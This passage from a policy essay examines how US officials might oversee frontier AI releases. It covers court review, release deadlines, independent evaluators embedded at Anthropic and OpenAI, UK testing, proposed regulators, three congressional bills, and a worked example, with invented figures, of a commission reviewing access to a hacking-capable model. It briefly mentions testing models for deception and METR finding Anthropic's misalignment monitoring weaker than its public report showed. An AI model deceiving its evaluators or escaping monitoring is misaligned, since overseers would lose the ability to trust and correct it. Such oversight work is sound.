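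The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to both open-weight and closed models, whatever legal authority officials use. A new AI law with good procedures would achieve little if officials could avoid it by sending another export-control letter.

Deadlines are harder to design because their effect depends on what happens when one passes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the agency having enough staff to finish on time. If a missed deadline instead blocked release, officials could hold back a model by doing nothing. One compromise would give vetted users access when the deadline passes and let officials extend the hold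 on public release only if they produce new evidence.

Court review mostly limits excessive restrictions. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon in September suggests they will often defer to the government on security. If developers can easily challenge restrictions, they may also get dangerous models released. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, raises a similar concern about a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which he says would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

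Courts can also force disclosure. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that agencies faced a lawsuit in September over how little they had revealed about their testing. But a lawsuit is a poor check on leniency toward classified use, because people harmed by that leniency will rarely learn the cause. A better model is the board that inspects nuclear weapons sites and advises the Energy Secretary. A similar board for AI could visit classified programs, recommend changes and publish whatever is safe to release.

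### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

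OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that cover four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

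METR has shown that it will publish criticism. On October 20 it released a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers could not check all of METR's evidence.

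Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government examiners, an AI developer decides which evaluators to let in, what they may look at and whether to invite them back. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to avoid some disputes with the developer.

Congress could reduce this dependence by making access a legal duty. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation should require independent monitors at every AI company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer choose who assesses them. The White House's "SI Force" has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

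Independent evaluators such as METR do not want the model for spying, so they do not share the government's conflict of interest. If officials called a model too unreliable for hospitals, METR's findings could support or undermine that claim. But METR would not see what the NSA did with the model afterwards, and it has no special knowledge of which hospitals have good security.

### A second opinion from an ally

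The UK's AI Security Institute could provide a check that the White House does not control. British and American testers would receive the same version of a model on the same day and record their conclusions before comparing them. They would then publish whether they had agreed, even if the details had to stay secret.

British officials gain little from an exclusive American lead, so they would have good reason to question restrictions that went too far, especially ones that kept a model from British hospitals and banks. They might be less likely to notice when a model was cleared too easily, since GCHQ and the NSA could both want it cleared. The institute could reduce this problem by promising never to give GCHQ its test copies for use in operations.

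The arrangement would also need more than goodwill to protect it. In September, the White House interrupted British testing with only a request to two developers. An agreement between the two governments could give developers a standing right to share models with both institutes, except where there is a specific, written concern about theft. Developers would have to trust a second government with their secrets, but several have already done so.

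### A separate regulator and the compromise of 2017

Congress could create a separate regulator that has no need to use the models itself, as it created a separate regulator for civilian nuclear power. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

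Lawmakers have proposed several homes for this work:

- *The Energy Department.* A 2025 bill would require it to offer standardized and classified testing of AI systems, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department has experience with classified science, but it also makes nuclear weapons and spent decades judging the safety of its own factories.
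- *The Department of Homeland Security.* It could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies under a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But CISA, which already has Mythos Preview, is part of the department.
- *A new Department of Artificial Intelligence.* Senator Bernie Sanders would create one and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The department could start without any operational use for models. A president could still fire its secretary at any time.

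A regulator's place in the government matters less if the White House directs its staff anyway. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Congress could require a record of such contacts and give the regulator's leaders fixed terms.

Supporters of early access will object that a separate judge would make the military wait. Congress dealt with a similar complaint in 2017, when the Pentagon sought the power to authorize unapproved medical products for troops. Military doctors wanted freeze-dried plasma, which medics can carry without a freezer and mix with water to treat a bleeding soldier. French forces already used it, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any version.

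Congress left the decision with the FDA. In Public Law 115-92, signed in December 2017, it widened the range of military emergencies in which the FDA could authorize unapproved products and told the agency to speed up reviews of the military's priorities. The FDA authorized the French plasma for American troops in July 2018.

An AI regulator could work the same way, first reviewing the models the NSA said it needed most urgently. That would limit leniency without much delay, provided the regulator had enough staff. The FDA already employed thousands of experts in 2017, whereas the Commerce Department's AI testing center is small. The precedent also has little bearing on excess restriction, since the Pentagon was not trying to keep plasma from civilian hospitals.

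### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
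| Rule for release | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Status | Revision of a July bill that did not leave committee | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft published December 2 |

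The MONITOR bill would give officials the most leverage. If a developer cannot release a model without approval, an official can hold it back by not answering, and the developer may offer early access or computing capacity to get a reply. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The bill could at least replace secret requests with a process that courts and Congress can examine.

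The SAFE AI bill would do the most to limit leniency toward developers. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties, due process and emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger". But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could stop a model before the new standards existed, much as they can today.

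Government evaluators inside a company would also be the first officials to learn about a new model that agencies might want to use. Without a rule limiting the purpose of their access, they could end up finding models for those agencies. The sponsors did not mention limits on agencies' own use when they announced their outline.

The July version of FRONTIER had a more explicit gap. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. But it excluded risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", the customer whose conflict of interest matters most. A developer would therefore not have to plan for harm, however large, that a model might cause in lawful military or intelligence work.

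The bill's safety standard could also allow a conflict. A model's safeguards would be adequate if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but the definition did not specify whose benefits counted. An evaluator close to the intelligence agencies could count the agencies' gains and approve a model that a neutral evaluator would reject. The licensing rules required verifiers to show independence only from the AI industry, and a requirement of independence from government customers would be easy to add.

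In other ways, the July bill improved on the current system. The new office would have had to write its rules through public notice and comment. The bill also set a public threshold for coverage, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, instead of a classified one. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall outside the bill's coverage. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for relying on private specialists and letting Commerce step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

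Once that power applied, Commerce could suspend or restrict even models that a developer used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The essay also criticizes how little the bill did to set up the office responsible. A weak office might have to borrow experts from the NSA. PolicyRisk notes that the bill would also have exempted the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. Outsiders finally obtained the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study through such a request.

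All three bills would increase the Commerce Department's conflicts of interest. The department promotes American industry, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and it licenses exports, a process in which the Defense Department has a say. The same secretary could judge a model's safety, help its developer sell abroad and decide which foreigners may use it. An office with its own budget and a Senate-confirmed head who is protected from removal would be less exposed to these conflicts. The July FRONTIER bill instead let the secretary appoint the under secretary in charge.

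None of the bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto the bills. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

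### A request to add 70 organizations

The strongest design would combine several of these arrangements. Suppose Congress has created a five-member commission outside the Commerce Department. Its members serve fixed terms, and the commission has no need for the models itself. A developer asks it to let 70 more organizations use a restricted model that is very good at hacking. The April dispute over Mythos involved the same number of organizations. The deadlines and results below are invented.

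1. *The request.* The developer lists what each organization would use the model for, who could log in and how it would protect its account. The commission's staff open a public file showing the date and the number of applicants.
2. *Evidence from agencies.* Within five working days, the NSA, CISA and others submit what they know about particular applicants. The NSA might report that a foreign intelligence service has broken into one company's network. It can do this secretly, but it has to name the applicant and the risk, and it has no vote.
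3. *Review.* The staff and an outside assessor check every applicant against NIST's published criteria. If each takes one reviewer two days, the job takes 140 reviewer-days, so ten reviewers can finish in 14 working days. British testers who have already examined the model add their opinion of its safeguards.
4. *Decision.* By the 20th working day, the staff director approves 60 organizations, approves six more on condition that they fix specific security problems, and refuses four. The file records the evidence, any disagreement and the reasons for each decision. The commission publishes the totals and whatever reasons it safely can.
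5. *Appeal.* The developer, a refused organization or an objecting agency can appeal to the five commissioners, who have ten working days to answer. After that, any of them can go to a federal appeals court, which can read the secret evidence in private.

If the staff miss their deadline, applicants that meet the criteria and face no objection get access. The others wait up to ten more working days for the commissioners to decide. In an emergency, the president can impose a 14-day hold, but must give Congress written reasons and needs new evidence to renew it.

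A shortage of computing capacity is not a reason for refusal. An agency that fears 70 new customers will slow the model down can pay for reserved capacity or issue a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

The same commission would handle the government's own requests, since otherwise the design would only prevent too much restriction. An NSA team that wanted the model for operations would submit a classified request, and cleared reviewers would hold the team to the same security standard as a bank. In an emergency, the team could start work before the decision, but it would have to log what it did and tell an outside inspector within a day.

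Twenty working days is slow by the standards of AI. If Chinese models are only three months behind, those four weeks are almost a third of the time defenders have before an adversary gets a similar model. The commission could shorten the wait by approving organizations in advance, so that a hospital network that passed in March would not need a full review for the next model in June.

The NSA could also try to control the outcome by objecting to nearly every applicant on secret grounds. The commissioners and Congress would be able to see this in the file. If the agency objected to 50 of the 70 applicants and the commissioners found good evidence against only four, they would have reason to examine its next objections more carefully. The file would be less useful if a president replaced the commissioners with people who never disagreed with the NSA. Trump's dismissal of a nuclear safety commissioner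 in 2025 shows that fixed terms may not prevent this.
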